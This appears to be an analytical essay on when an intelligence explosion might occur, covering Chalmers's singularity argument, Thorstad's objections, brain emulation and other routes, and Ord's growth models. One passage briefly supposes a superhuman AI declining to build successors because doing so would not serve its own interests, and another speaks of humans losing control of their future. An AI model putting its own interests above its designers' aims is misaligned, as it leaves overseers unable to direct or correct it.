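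The second premise depends on how the first AI is created. Chalmers calls a method extendible if it is easy to improve and improving it yields more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, since getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Emulation on its own probably isn't, because copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. For the third premise, Chalmers uses Good's reasoning.

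### What a delay does to the argument

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. If we read "within centuries" as 300 years and "within decades" as 50, counting from 2010, the premises put AI by 2310, AI+ by 2360 and superintelligence by 2410. If AI arrives in 2070 instead of 2040, all three premises can still be true. The explosion would presumably come thirty years later, unless the later stages also changed in length, but Chalmers's conclusion would need no revision. Even if AI took 400 years, we could change "300 years" to "400" in the first premise and make the date in the conclusion a century later, and the argument would still be valid.

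Dated forecasts have no such protection. Two of the four that Chalmers lists have failed, Good's and Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast of a singularity by 2021. Yudkowsky had disowned his well before 2021. Neither failure is a reason to doubt that human-level AI, once it exists, would lead to something more intelligent.

The argument gains this robustness by being imprecise about timing. In *When Is "Soon"?*, the economist Robin Hanson contrasted Chalmers's "within centuries" with Yudkowsky's scenarios, in which a machine in a basement might become powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world. Hanson also complained that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would lead to vast intelligence anyway. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered that this ignores the time limit. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade,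 and 300 years at that rate would add 90 points. That might take people past today's human level, but the gain would be far smaller than the gap between a mouse and a human. The conclusion would be close to trivial without its loose deadlines.

A delay can still weaken the argument, depending on its cause. If AI is late because funding dried up, the case for the first premise is unchanged, but if the brain relies on some process that no artefact can reproduce, the premise is false whatever the date. Chalmers acknowledges a milder version of this problem. By 2010, every approach to AI had proved surprisingly hard, and he accepted that the failure of reasonable-looking predictions should make us reassess our beliefs "in significant ways". How far to lower the probability after a given wait is a separate question. Chalmers would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, yet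 he put the probability of its arrival before 2100 at somewhat over a half. When one critic objected that AI was still far off, he replied that this counted against forecasts of years, and perhaps decades, but hardly against forecasts of centuries.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom weakened Chalmers's evolutionary argument by pointing out that intelligence might evolve on only a tiny fraction of planets. Anyone able to ask the question would necessarily be on one of them, so our own existence tells us little about how easily intelligence evolves. Chalmers thought there were decent answers to this objection, but he gave the argument a supporting role and relied mainly on emulation. He roughly estimated that it would take most of this century to simulate individual cells and their connections, another century for the remaining structure of the brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings.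 A twenty-year delay in AGI would be small on that timescale.

The cause of a delay can also weaken the second premise. Suppose machine learning stalls and the first human-level AI, decades late, is an emulated brain. Emulation isn't clearly extendible, so going beyond human level would need another method. Chalmers expects emulated researchers on fast hardware to help find one, and he may be right, but "soon after" is less certain than if machine learning had succeeded.

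Longevity therapies play no part in this argument. The first premise is about building a human-level system, the second about improving the method that built it, and the third about what improved systems can build. None requires any particular researcher to live longer, and a window of centuries already spans several generations of researchers. Chalmers does list a cure for all known diseases among the possible benefits of an explosion. The explosion's date also affects how much people need longevity therapies, since the later it comes, the longer they must live to benefit from it.

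### Defeaters

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from "manifesting their capacities to create intelligent systems". He avoids defining it more broadly as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would reduce the argument to the trivial claim that there will be a singularity unless something prevents one. Limits on what intelligence can achieve are therefore not defeaters; if they exist, they make a premise false.

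Some defeaters are situational. A nuclear war could destroy the industry that AI research depends on, or energy or money could run out. Other defeaters are motivational. People may lose interest in building AI, or governments may forbid it. A system above human level might also decline to create successors, either because its designers made it that way or because it realised that a successor would not serve its interests.

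A delay moves the whole sequence later, while a defeater suspends it, so that the argument no longer guarantees that superintelligence will ever come. The difference depends partly on how long the obstacle lasts. A war that sets technology back fifty years causes a delay, but a war that ends civilisation permanently is a defeater. A ban delays AI for as long as governments can enforce it. Chalmers doubted that prevention could work indefinitely, and reported a discussion at the West Point military academy whose consensus was that the United States wouldn't attempt it, for fear that a foreign power would get there first. Unwilling machines could suspend the sequence even after AGI had arrived on schedule, and then we couldn't infer the date of the explosion from the date of AGI.

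Goertzel's "AI nanny", the surveillance system meant to hold back the Singularity, is a defeater that people would build on purpose. Chalmers argued that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so an ordinary AI one level more intelligent would probably exist by the time the nanny was ready. Avoiding this would take worldwide coordination, which a single breakaway project could defeat. Chalmers still thought motivational defeaters were the most likely reason an explosion would not happen, though he found it far from obvious that there would be any.

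### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers uses defeaters to close the first gap in Good's argument. To close the second, he needs to assume that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis. Under this thesis, if one system is 10% more intelligent than another, the best system it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other can design.

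From there the argument is a simple induction. Let AI₁ be the first system above the human level and AI₀ its creator, and suppose AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than AI₀. By the thesis, AI₁ can build a system 10% more intelligent than itself, which can do the same, and so on. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 such steps are enough. The thesis has to hold only for one line of systems over that many generations.

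If returns diminish, intelligence may level off instead of exploding. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Even after infinitely many steps, intelligence ends up only about 21% above where it began. If the machines worked faster, they would only reach the same ceiling sooner. The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this objection, and Chalmers replied that his argument stipulates steps of at least a fixed size, so McDermott had found no error in the logic. That is correct, but it leaves open whether real systems would take such steps.

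The induction doesn't fix how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations take 49 years at one a year and about four years at one a month. Chalmers notes that the derivation leaves out the words "soon after", and he restores them with an extra premise, that systems above the human level will run on much faster hardware than brains. He distinguishes the resulting "speed explosion" from the intelligence explosion, and either could happen without the other. In Yudkowsky's 1996 version of the speed explosion, computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' subjective time. Once the designers are machines, each doubling also doubles their own speed, so successive doublings take two calendar years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many fit into four years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the general condition for infinite growth in finite time: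 the generation times must add up to a finite total while the gains add up to an infinite one. Superintelligence needs only a finite gain, so it could arrive even if that condition is not met.

Chalmers admits that the thesis depends on how one measures intelligence. Three systems might score 100, 110 and 121, each 10% higher than the last. On a logarithmic scale, the same systems score 2.00, 2.04 and 2.08, so the percentage gains shrink and the thesis fails. He therefore restricts it to scales that fit our ordinary sense of who is more intelligent, which is reasonable but not very precise.

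Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't require general intelligence. It requires a capacity, such as programming skill, that is linked to abilities we care about and whose growth increases the ability to create systems with more of it. In principle, a system well below the human level overall could start the process if it could improve itself, so a late AGI would not necessarily mean a late explosion. Chalmers doesn't find it obvious that such systems exist, and he also allows that enhanced human brains could be the first stage.

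A teacher in one of his audiences offered a parody in which a "superteacher" is better than any existing teacher at every teaching activity. Training teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could train still better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen, because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain sets a limit. Good's argument has the same form, so its form can't make it convincing. The argument depends on a proportionality thesis that fails for teaching but would have to hold for machine design.

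### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most sustained case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, so his case does not address when AGI will arrive. He disputes the assumption that machine intelligence would then undergo sustained, accelerating growth until it is orders of magnitude greater than that of people.

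By Thorstad's standard, even exponential growth is often too slow. A thousandfold gain in intelligence takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years if intelligence doubles every two years. Twenty years falls within Chalmers's "decades", so some growth that is too slow by Thorstad's standard would still satisfy Chalmers's third premise.

Thorstad first argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and so needs extraordinary evidence. This affects how confident we should be that an explosion will occur, but not when it would occur. A commenter on the online forum post *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* replied that world output has accelerated over most of recorded history, so continued acceleration would not be extraordinary. That is some reason not to start with a low probability. But growth has fallen behind that pattern in recent decades, and the commenter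 conceded that an economic explosion wouldn't imply an intelligence explosion.

Another objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and only a huge increase in labour and capital kept Moore's law going. Falling research productivity could slow an intelligence explosion, or prevent it if the decline is steep enough.

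At one doubling every two years, the period covers about 21 doublings, so each took roughly 15% more research than the one before. Suppose that doubling the number of transistors also let twice as many AI researchers run. Research effort would then double each time, while the research needed would grow by only 15%, so each doubling would take a little under three fifths as long as the last. Progress can therefore accelerate despite diminishing returns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds diminishing returns into an economic model and still finds an explosion whenever the total returns exceed a threshold, so the outcome depends on how strong the feedback is. Under Riley Harris's 2024 summary of Thorstad's paper, one commenter similarly cited growth models that explode despite strongly diminishing returns. A defender replied that Thorstad had never called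 diminishing returns decisive, only a reason to demand strong arguments.

The third objection is that there would be bottlenecks, which mainly affect how fast the explosion happens. If nine tenths of a computation can be made instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the whole computation becomes only ten times faster. Factories, mines and power plants also take time to build. Commenters on Harris's summary replied that developers can often work around a shortage, for instance by finding algorithms that learn from less data. Some delays will surely remain, but even if every generation of AI took an unavoidable six months, Chalmers's 49 steps would take about 25 years, which is slow for an explosion but still "within decades".

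The fourth objection concerns physical limits, which determine where growth stops. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that energy, heat and cost are growing problems. A ceiling just above the human level would prevent an explosion, while one at a thousand times human intelligence would allow an explosion before ending it. Chalmers agrees that physics sets limits but thinks it unlikely that evolution happened to stop near them. Even if it did, he argues, great speed might have much the same effect as greater intelligence, since a being that could do in a second what the Manhattan Project's scientists did in years would be far beyond us.

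Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If he is right, explosive growth in intelligence requires even more explosive growth in computing power, so an intelligence explosion might be slow or might not happen at all. But the evidence depends on how performance is measured. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

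More computing power can also run more automated researchers. In the discussion of Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson's *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), a critic objected that running several copies of a chatbot doesn't make its ideas several times better. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of an automated researcher would work on different problems in parallel, as copies of a talented engineer would. The critic expected a company staffed by one person's clones to share all of that person's blind spots. Both points seem right, and they suggest that extra copies help a lot at first and less later.

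### Is one good step enough?

Thorstad also argues that the positive case for sustained growth is thin. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. A fairly small difference in design ability led to a computer in one case and nothing important in the other. Thorstad replies that the comparison covers only one point, at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Thorstad adds that it confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer.

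The first criticism seems decisive against the example, since one success can't establish 49 in a row, but not against the thesis. The same gap remains in current work on self-improving AI. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) warns that even if a system is shown to get better at improving AI over a few generations, sustained acceleration may not follow.

Thorstad also disputes the argument in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which sets the rate of growth in intelligence equal to design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each further unit of intelligence requires. If machines do the designing, effort rises in proportion to their intelligence, I, and with constant recalcitrance, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom gets faster growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. The growth rate is then proportional to I², and intelligence becomes infinite at a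 finite date. His evidence was that computing power had doubled every eighteen months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort had not been constant, as the semiconductor figures show, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

The difference this makes is easy to calculate. Suppose intelligence starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 100% a year.

| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance... | Type of growth | Time to reach 100 times the starting level |
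|---|---|---|
| falls in inverse proportion | hyperbolic | 1 year |
| stays constant | exponential | 4.6 years |
| rises with its square root | quadratic | 18 years |
| rises in proportion | linear | 99 years |
| rises with its square | slower than linear | 5,000 years |

Growth eventually reaches the target in every row. Thorstad's correction rules out the evidence for the first row, and on his view of the record the true path lies somewhere below the second. Superintelligence would then arrive between about a decade and several millennia after AGI, and the delays near the bottom of the table are so long that in practice they are no different from never. A lower starting rate lengthens the time in every row. At 10% a year, even exponential growth takes 46 years.

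Defenders have since made some concessions. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, concedes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but holds that self-improvement could still quickly change AI's capabilities in ways that matter for safety. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson likewise separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to support and nearly as worrying, but also defend the strong version with evidence on progress in machine learning.

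The forum discussion of *Summary* shows why the two sides can agree about the growth but disagree about the hypothesis. A critic asked why explosive growth needs to last more than a few days. The answer was that growth which soon fades resembles the rise in population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a break in history. The critic replied that the break comes when humans are no longer the most intelligent agents and have lost control of their future, however growth continues afterwards. On that view, which is close to Vinge's, a short burst past the human level would be enough, and most of Thorstad's objections concern what happens after the Singularity has begun.

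## Other routes to superhuman intelligence if AI is late

Vinge dated the Singularity from the first superhuman mind of any kind, so another technology could bring it about if AI is late. The variety of possible routes made him more confident that it would occur. How much the other routes affect the date depends on how soon they could succeed and whether the causes of a delay in AI would delay them too.

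### The candidates

Vinge's four routes were computers, networks, human–machine interfaces and biological improvement of the brain. He called building on people and their tools "intelligence amplification", and thought it was probably much easier than pure AI because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. Of the projects he proposed, he saw the fastest progress in using the Internet as a combined human and machine tool, and he thought this might bring the Singularity first.

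Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists five routes: AI, whole brain emulation, enhancement of biological cognition, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a forum guide to the book, he thought interfaces were unlikely to yield superintelligence, but biological enhancement might yield a weak form of it. Enhanced people and better organisations could also speed up work on AI and emulation.

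Only some of these routes could drive the loop that Good described. An emulated researcher could do so if it could learn. Its operators could copy it, run it on faster chips, and set the copies to improve the software and hardware they run on. Enhanced people could look for better ways to enhance people, but each round would have to wait for children to grow up. Interfaces and networks help people work faster or together, which speeds up research but leaves the researchers' brains mostly unchanged.

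### Brain emulation

A brain emulation reproduces the processes inside a brain that cause its behaviour, as well as the behaviour itself. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. Building an emulation requires a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of its neurons' activity, and a model fitted to both.

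The largest finished map, by number of neurons, covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced it in September after a decade of work. It has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 500,000 times as many, and they write that modelling it "remains out of reach". The most detailed map of a mammal's brain circuits published by April 2025 covers one cubic millimetre of a mouse. More than 150 researchers worked on it over nine years, and Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see* (2025) puts it at about a thousandth of the mouse's full wiring. (The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* makes it a five-hundredth.)

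A map of a brain's wiring isn't enough to emulate it. Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but nobody has produced a faithful emulation of it. The best recordings capture only about half of its 300 or so neurons at once, for a few minutes. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the model can't form memories because it lacks rules for how connections change with experience. A human emulation with the same defect would be useless as a researcher because it couldn't learn from its results.

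In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years. If that succeeds, a mouse might follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these figures optimistic and says the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years.

The costs suggest that the allowance is needed. Reconstructing one neuron's wiring cost about $16,500 for the first worm and now costs about $100 in small animals. Mapping a human brain for $50 billion would require a price below 60 cents per neuron, a further drop about as large, proportionally, as that of the past four decades. At the same average pace, the price would reach that level in the mid-2060s. Automated checking of the maps could bring the date forward, but mammal neurons are larger than fly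 neurons and cost more to reconstruct.

The first human emulation might also be a poor starting point for an intelligence explosion. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, with wiring largely guessed from an MRI scan, and the model ran at 1/120 of natural speed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum memo written with AI assistance, estimates that one realistic emulation running at natural speed would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that rate, all the world's AI chips could run a few thousand emulations at most. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that work on emulation would probably lead to brain-inspired AI before it produced even a crude copy of a human mind.

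### Embryo selection

Embryo selection is the most practical form of biological enhancement. A clinic fertilises several eggs, reads the embryos' DNA, and implants the one with the highest predicted score for some trait. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If simple genetic differences account for half the variance, and half of that occurs between siblings, embryos from the same parents differ with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing it with a perfect predictor would add about 11.5 points. Shulman and Bostrom published the same figure in 2014. Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten would raise the gain only to about 19 points.

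Real genetic predictors are much weaker. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 2.5 IQ points with the genetic data then available. In 2024 The Guardian reported that an American company, Heliospect, was offering prospective parents a gain of more than six points.

The greater obstacle is time. A child conceived in 2027 would begin research about 2050, and the benefit of a second round of selection would come a generation later. At 25 years a generation, the 49 steps in Chalmers's induction would take more than 1,200 years, assuming biology allowed gains on that scale. Biologists might shorten the process by making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells and running many rounds of selection in a laboratory. The resulting child would still need more than twenty years to grow up and train. Thousands of unusually able scientists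 could speed up research a good deal, but none would be at work before the middle of the century.

### Implants and networks

Brain implants have improved quickly, but at restoring lost abilities rather than increasing intelligence. In October 2026 a Neuralink volunteer moved a cursor by thought at a record 11.32 bits per second (Antipov, *Рекорд мозга*, 2026). An able-bodied person using a mouse manages 8 to 10 (Tesla North, *From Paralysis to Neuroscience*, 2026). Another implant let a paralysed person type 22 words a minute (Scientific American, *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*). The devices now roughly match a healthy hand, which greatly helps people who can't use theirs but gives no advantage to anyone else.

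Links between brains and computers are getting faster. *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2026) reports that an implant passed that rate in a preclinical benchmark. Vinge had guessed that even 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke victims. His example of a high-bandwidth link was something like the optic nerve, which carries about a million bits per second, or 5,000 times the benchmark rate. He also saw that bandwidth alone wouldn't be enough, because a link that adds to the brain's existing paths needs neurons that can use it. He suggested that the brain might have to grow up with the implant in place, starting with experiments on animal embryos. If human enhancement took that course, it would have to wait for a generation to grow up, as embryo selection would.

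Medical testing adds more years. In November 2026 American regulators allowed Neuralink to begin its first pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company has worked with just over 30 participants so far and that the implant remains investigational. The trial is for people with paralysis and does not test whether the implant makes anyone more intelligent.

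Networks are the only route already in use everywhere. Billions of people have joined the Internet since 1993, and it has made research faster, but it has shown no sign of becoming a superhuman intelligence. One of Vinge's smaller proposals was to let teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. Players tried it, and for some years the teams beat computers playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. Such teams are most valuable while the machine is still weak, so if AI came late, they would remain useful for longer as a way to speed up human research.

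### How far a second route limits the delay

If any one route is enough to bring about the Singularity, the earliest route to arrive sets its date. Suppose AI is expected in 5 years and the next route in 40, roughly Schons's estimate for human emulation if the work takes twenty years longer than hoped. The third column of the table gives the time until the Singularity if only AI is late, and the fourth gives it if the same cause delays both routes.

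| Delay to AI | AI arrives in | Only AI is late | Both routes are late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| 10 years | 15 years | 15 years | 15 years |
| 35 years | 40 years | 40 years | 40 years |
| 50 years | 55 years | 40 years | 55 years |

The second route makes no difference until AI is 35 years late. Before then, each year of delay to AI delays superhuman intelligence by a full year. Even the 40-year limit is optimistic, because it holds only if the first human emulation is already superhuman.

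Uncertainty about the dates weakens this conclusion slightly, because the second route might arrive surprisingly early, say with a 5% chance of arriving within 15 years. If AI is ten years late, an early arrival could save at most ten years, so the second route saves at most six months on average.

### Delays that the routes share

If AI is late, another route to superhuman intelligence limits the delay only if that route stays on schedule. Vinge says his first three routes depend in large part on better computer hardware, and another version of his essay adds that the biological route also depends on it indirectly. A war that closed the factories making advanced chips would therefore delay both AI and emulation. Embryo selection needs far less computing and might continue, unless the war also disrupted clinics and laboratories.

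Regulation could be more selective. A treaty against training large AI models need not affect fertility clinics. But if it limited the size of computing clusters, it would probably restrict emulations too, because each one needs so many chips. A government that banned AI for fear of superhuman minds would also have much the same reason to ban emulated ones. A permanent ban would block several routes at once.

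A shortage of scientists might delay the alternatives more than it delays AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so losing a few teams could set the field back by years. If investors lost faith in AI, however, some of its engineers and money might move to emulation, and AI's delay would then bring emulation sooner. The forum memo accepts that spending on the scale of AI's would shift emulation's timeline considerably, but its author doubts that this will happen before AGI.

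AI also helps develop the alternatives to it. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain could take 17 years, and that human checking alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks the map would take about five years and $100 million, partly because a Google AI system cuts the checking about eightyfold. The other improvements are a gel that swells the tissue until ordinary microscopes can resolve it, and protein tags that give each neuron its own colour.

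Schons doubts that AI can speed up the whole process to the same degree, because much of the work is handling tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast that can go. The memo similarly concludes that if AGI arrived tomorrow, a human emulation would still take at least about a year, even with superintelligent help, because somebody would first have to prepare and scan the tissue and test the method on animals. Emulation could therefore follow soon after AGI, when nobody needs it as a substitute. If AI stalls, researchers keep their current tools but don't get the better ones that would have helped them, so emulation arrives later too.

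Why AI is late also matters. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believe, as a minority suspected in 1992, both a machine that matches the brain and a faithful copy of a brain would need more computing power. The brain scans used to make the copy might also have to record hundreds of kinds of molecule instead of a few. Embryo selection, the slowest route, would be unaffected because it relies on statistical links between genes and test scores and doesn't require understanding how the brain works. It is therefore the route least likely to fail for the same reasons as AI.

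The alternatives to AI affect the probability of superhuman intelligence more than its date. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online study guide to Bostrom's book, gives his reasoning: having several possible paths makes it more likely that at least one will succeed. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of ever producing superhuman intelligence and emulation a 50% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 90%. If those same odds already include a 10% risk of a catastrophe that ends both, the chance is about 86%, so shared risks reduce the benefit of a second route but don't remove it. Most of the added probability falls in the second half of this century or later, however, so the alternatives give little support to a forecast of 2030 or 2045.

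## How strong the self-improvement loop must be to run away

The other routes to superhuman intelligence are probably decades away, so the date of the Singularity depends mainly on what happens when AI systems do the work of improving AI. Chalmers assumed that each system could design a successor better than itself by at least a fixed percentage, and Thorstad doubted that such improvements would continue. Economists usually model this disagreement with a single equation, in which whether growth runs away depends on one number.

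### The growth equation

Let A be the capability of AI on some scale. The equation gives its rate of improvement:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here k sets the overall pace, and r is the feedback strength. When r is exactly 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, and growth is exponential. When r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the rate, so A keeps rising but by a smaller percentage each year. When r is above 1, the percentage keeps rising too, and A reaches infinity on a finite date. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote. If A starts at A₀, the wait is

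A₀¹⁻ʳ / (k(r − 1))

Suppose A₀ is 1 and k is 1 per year, so that AI at first improves at a rate of 100% a year. The wait is then 2 years at r = 1.5, 5 years at r = 1.2 and 20 years at r = 1.05.

| Feedback strength r | Years to a hundredfold gain | Years to a millionfold gain | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1.05 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 20 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 13.8 | never |
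| 0.95 | 5.2 | 19.9 | never |
| 0.5 | 18 | 2,000 | never |

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the last column to come true. The model must stop fitting reality before it reaches the asymptote. The middle columns are more useful, and they show no dramatic change at r = 1 in the short run. A hundredfold gain takes 4.1 years at r = 1.05 and 5.2 years at r = 0.95. But the same difference in r changes the time to a millionfold gain by a decade.

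The exponent r combines two opposing effects, which Ord takes from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Extra researchers speed up discovery but get in one another's way, so doubling their number multiplies discovery by only 2 to the power λ, where λ is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as knowledge grows, at a rate β. With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth can't run away. If AI does the research and uses computing power with efficiency A, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. This raises r to 1 + λ − β, so growth runs away if λ is larger than β. For example, if λ is 0.7, r is 1.2 when β is 0.5 and 0.9 when β is 0.8.

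Ord points out that this explosion increases the amount of AI labour without making any individual AI more intelligent. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more effective.

### What a delay costs

The equation contains no calendar date, so the curve has the same shape whenever it starts. If self-improvement begins a year late, AI reaches every later level exactly a year late. A full pause of one year also delays later levels by a year, whether it comes at the beginning or a month before the end. A year at half speed delays them by half a year, because it achieves only half a year's progress.

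A permanent slowdown costs more. Halving k for good doubles the wait, from five years to ten at r = 1.2. If the slowdown begins after three of the five years, the remaining two become four. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September 2026, as Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report. In the equation, such a policy lowers k and leaves r alone, so it postpones a runaway without preventing it. (This assumes that chips don't pile up in the meantime, which would raise k when work resumed.)

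An error in estimating r can change the date much more than a late start can. Lowering r from 1.2 to 1.1 adds five years to the wait, the same as a five-year pause, while lowering it from 1.05 to 1.01 adds eighty years.

### Growth without an asymptote

The power law is a convenient choice, and Ord asks how much depends on it. Suppose that the rate of improvement is some other function of capability, f(A). The time AI needs for each small gain is the size of the gain divided by the rate at that level. Adding up these times over all levels gives the wait for infinity:

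∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If the total time is finite, the growth curve has a vertical asymptote. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The function f must also stay positive, or growth would stop before reaching the asymptote. Starting from A = 1, the total time is one year for f(A) = A² and infinite for f(A) = A.

The power law leaves out a kind of growth between these cases. If f(A) = A log A, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, but A stays finite on every future date. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so starting from 10, A would be about 500 after one year, 25 million after two and 10²⁰ after three. Ord thinks such a function is plausible if AI researchers benefit slightly from one another's work, so that each contributes more as their number grows. He grants that only a narrow range of functions behaves this way and that a little duplication of effort could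 push growth out of that range.

### Generation time

The range becomes much wider once the model includes the time that each round of improvement takes. Each new system must be designed, trained and deployed before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this with the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone again. Those steps are too short to notice, but in AI development they may last months or years.

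The generation time is the length of one round of self-improvement. If it is fixed, or shrinks but never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so the total on that date is finite, however fast the gains grow. Capability can therefore have a vertical asymptote only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

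The time each round takes also has to shrink fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. If successive rounds take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total length grows without limit. If they take 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, they all fit into two years. The gains must also add up to infinity, but a gain of 1 per round is enough. The loop runs away if it meets both requirements, and only then.

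Ord illustrates this with two extreme loops. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n of a unit of time and multiplies A by 2 to the power A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, but it never reaches infinity in a finite time. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a unit and adds only 1/n to A, yet A reaches infinity after about a hundred times the length of the first round.

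Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a faster case in 1985. It works like Yudkowsky's speed explosion: AI takes over the research behind faster computers, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into four years. Ord notes that, in practice, there is a limit to how quickly a factory can produce a new generation of chips.

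Putting a floor under Solomonoff's generation times shows how much this matters.

| Shortest possible doubling | Years to 32-fold | Years to 1,000-fold | Years to a millionfold | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| One month | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.1 | never |
| Six months | 4.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 | never |

With no limit, everyone can agree that the Singularity comes in four years, because the curve passes every level above 32-fold in the last few weeks of that period. With a six-month floor, the curve has no asymptote, so the date could be 4.5 years away or 12, depending on how much capability counts as enough. Kurzweil's billionfold threshold faced the same objection, that the date depends on the level chosen, and moving from his trend lines to a self-improvement loop doesn't remove it.

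Ord thinks there is very likely a floor on how short the loop can get. Developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades, improving the main training run takes months, and rewriting the software around a model may take seconds. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they would soon run out of improvements if the slower ones made no progress. He sketches four phases: steady exponential growth at the speed of human research, a period of rising growth rates as machines shorten the loop, a much faster exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally a plateau. Progress could still be fast without an asymptote. If machines merely made the existing curve run ten times faster, the world would get a decade of AI progress every year.

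### When the loop sustains itself

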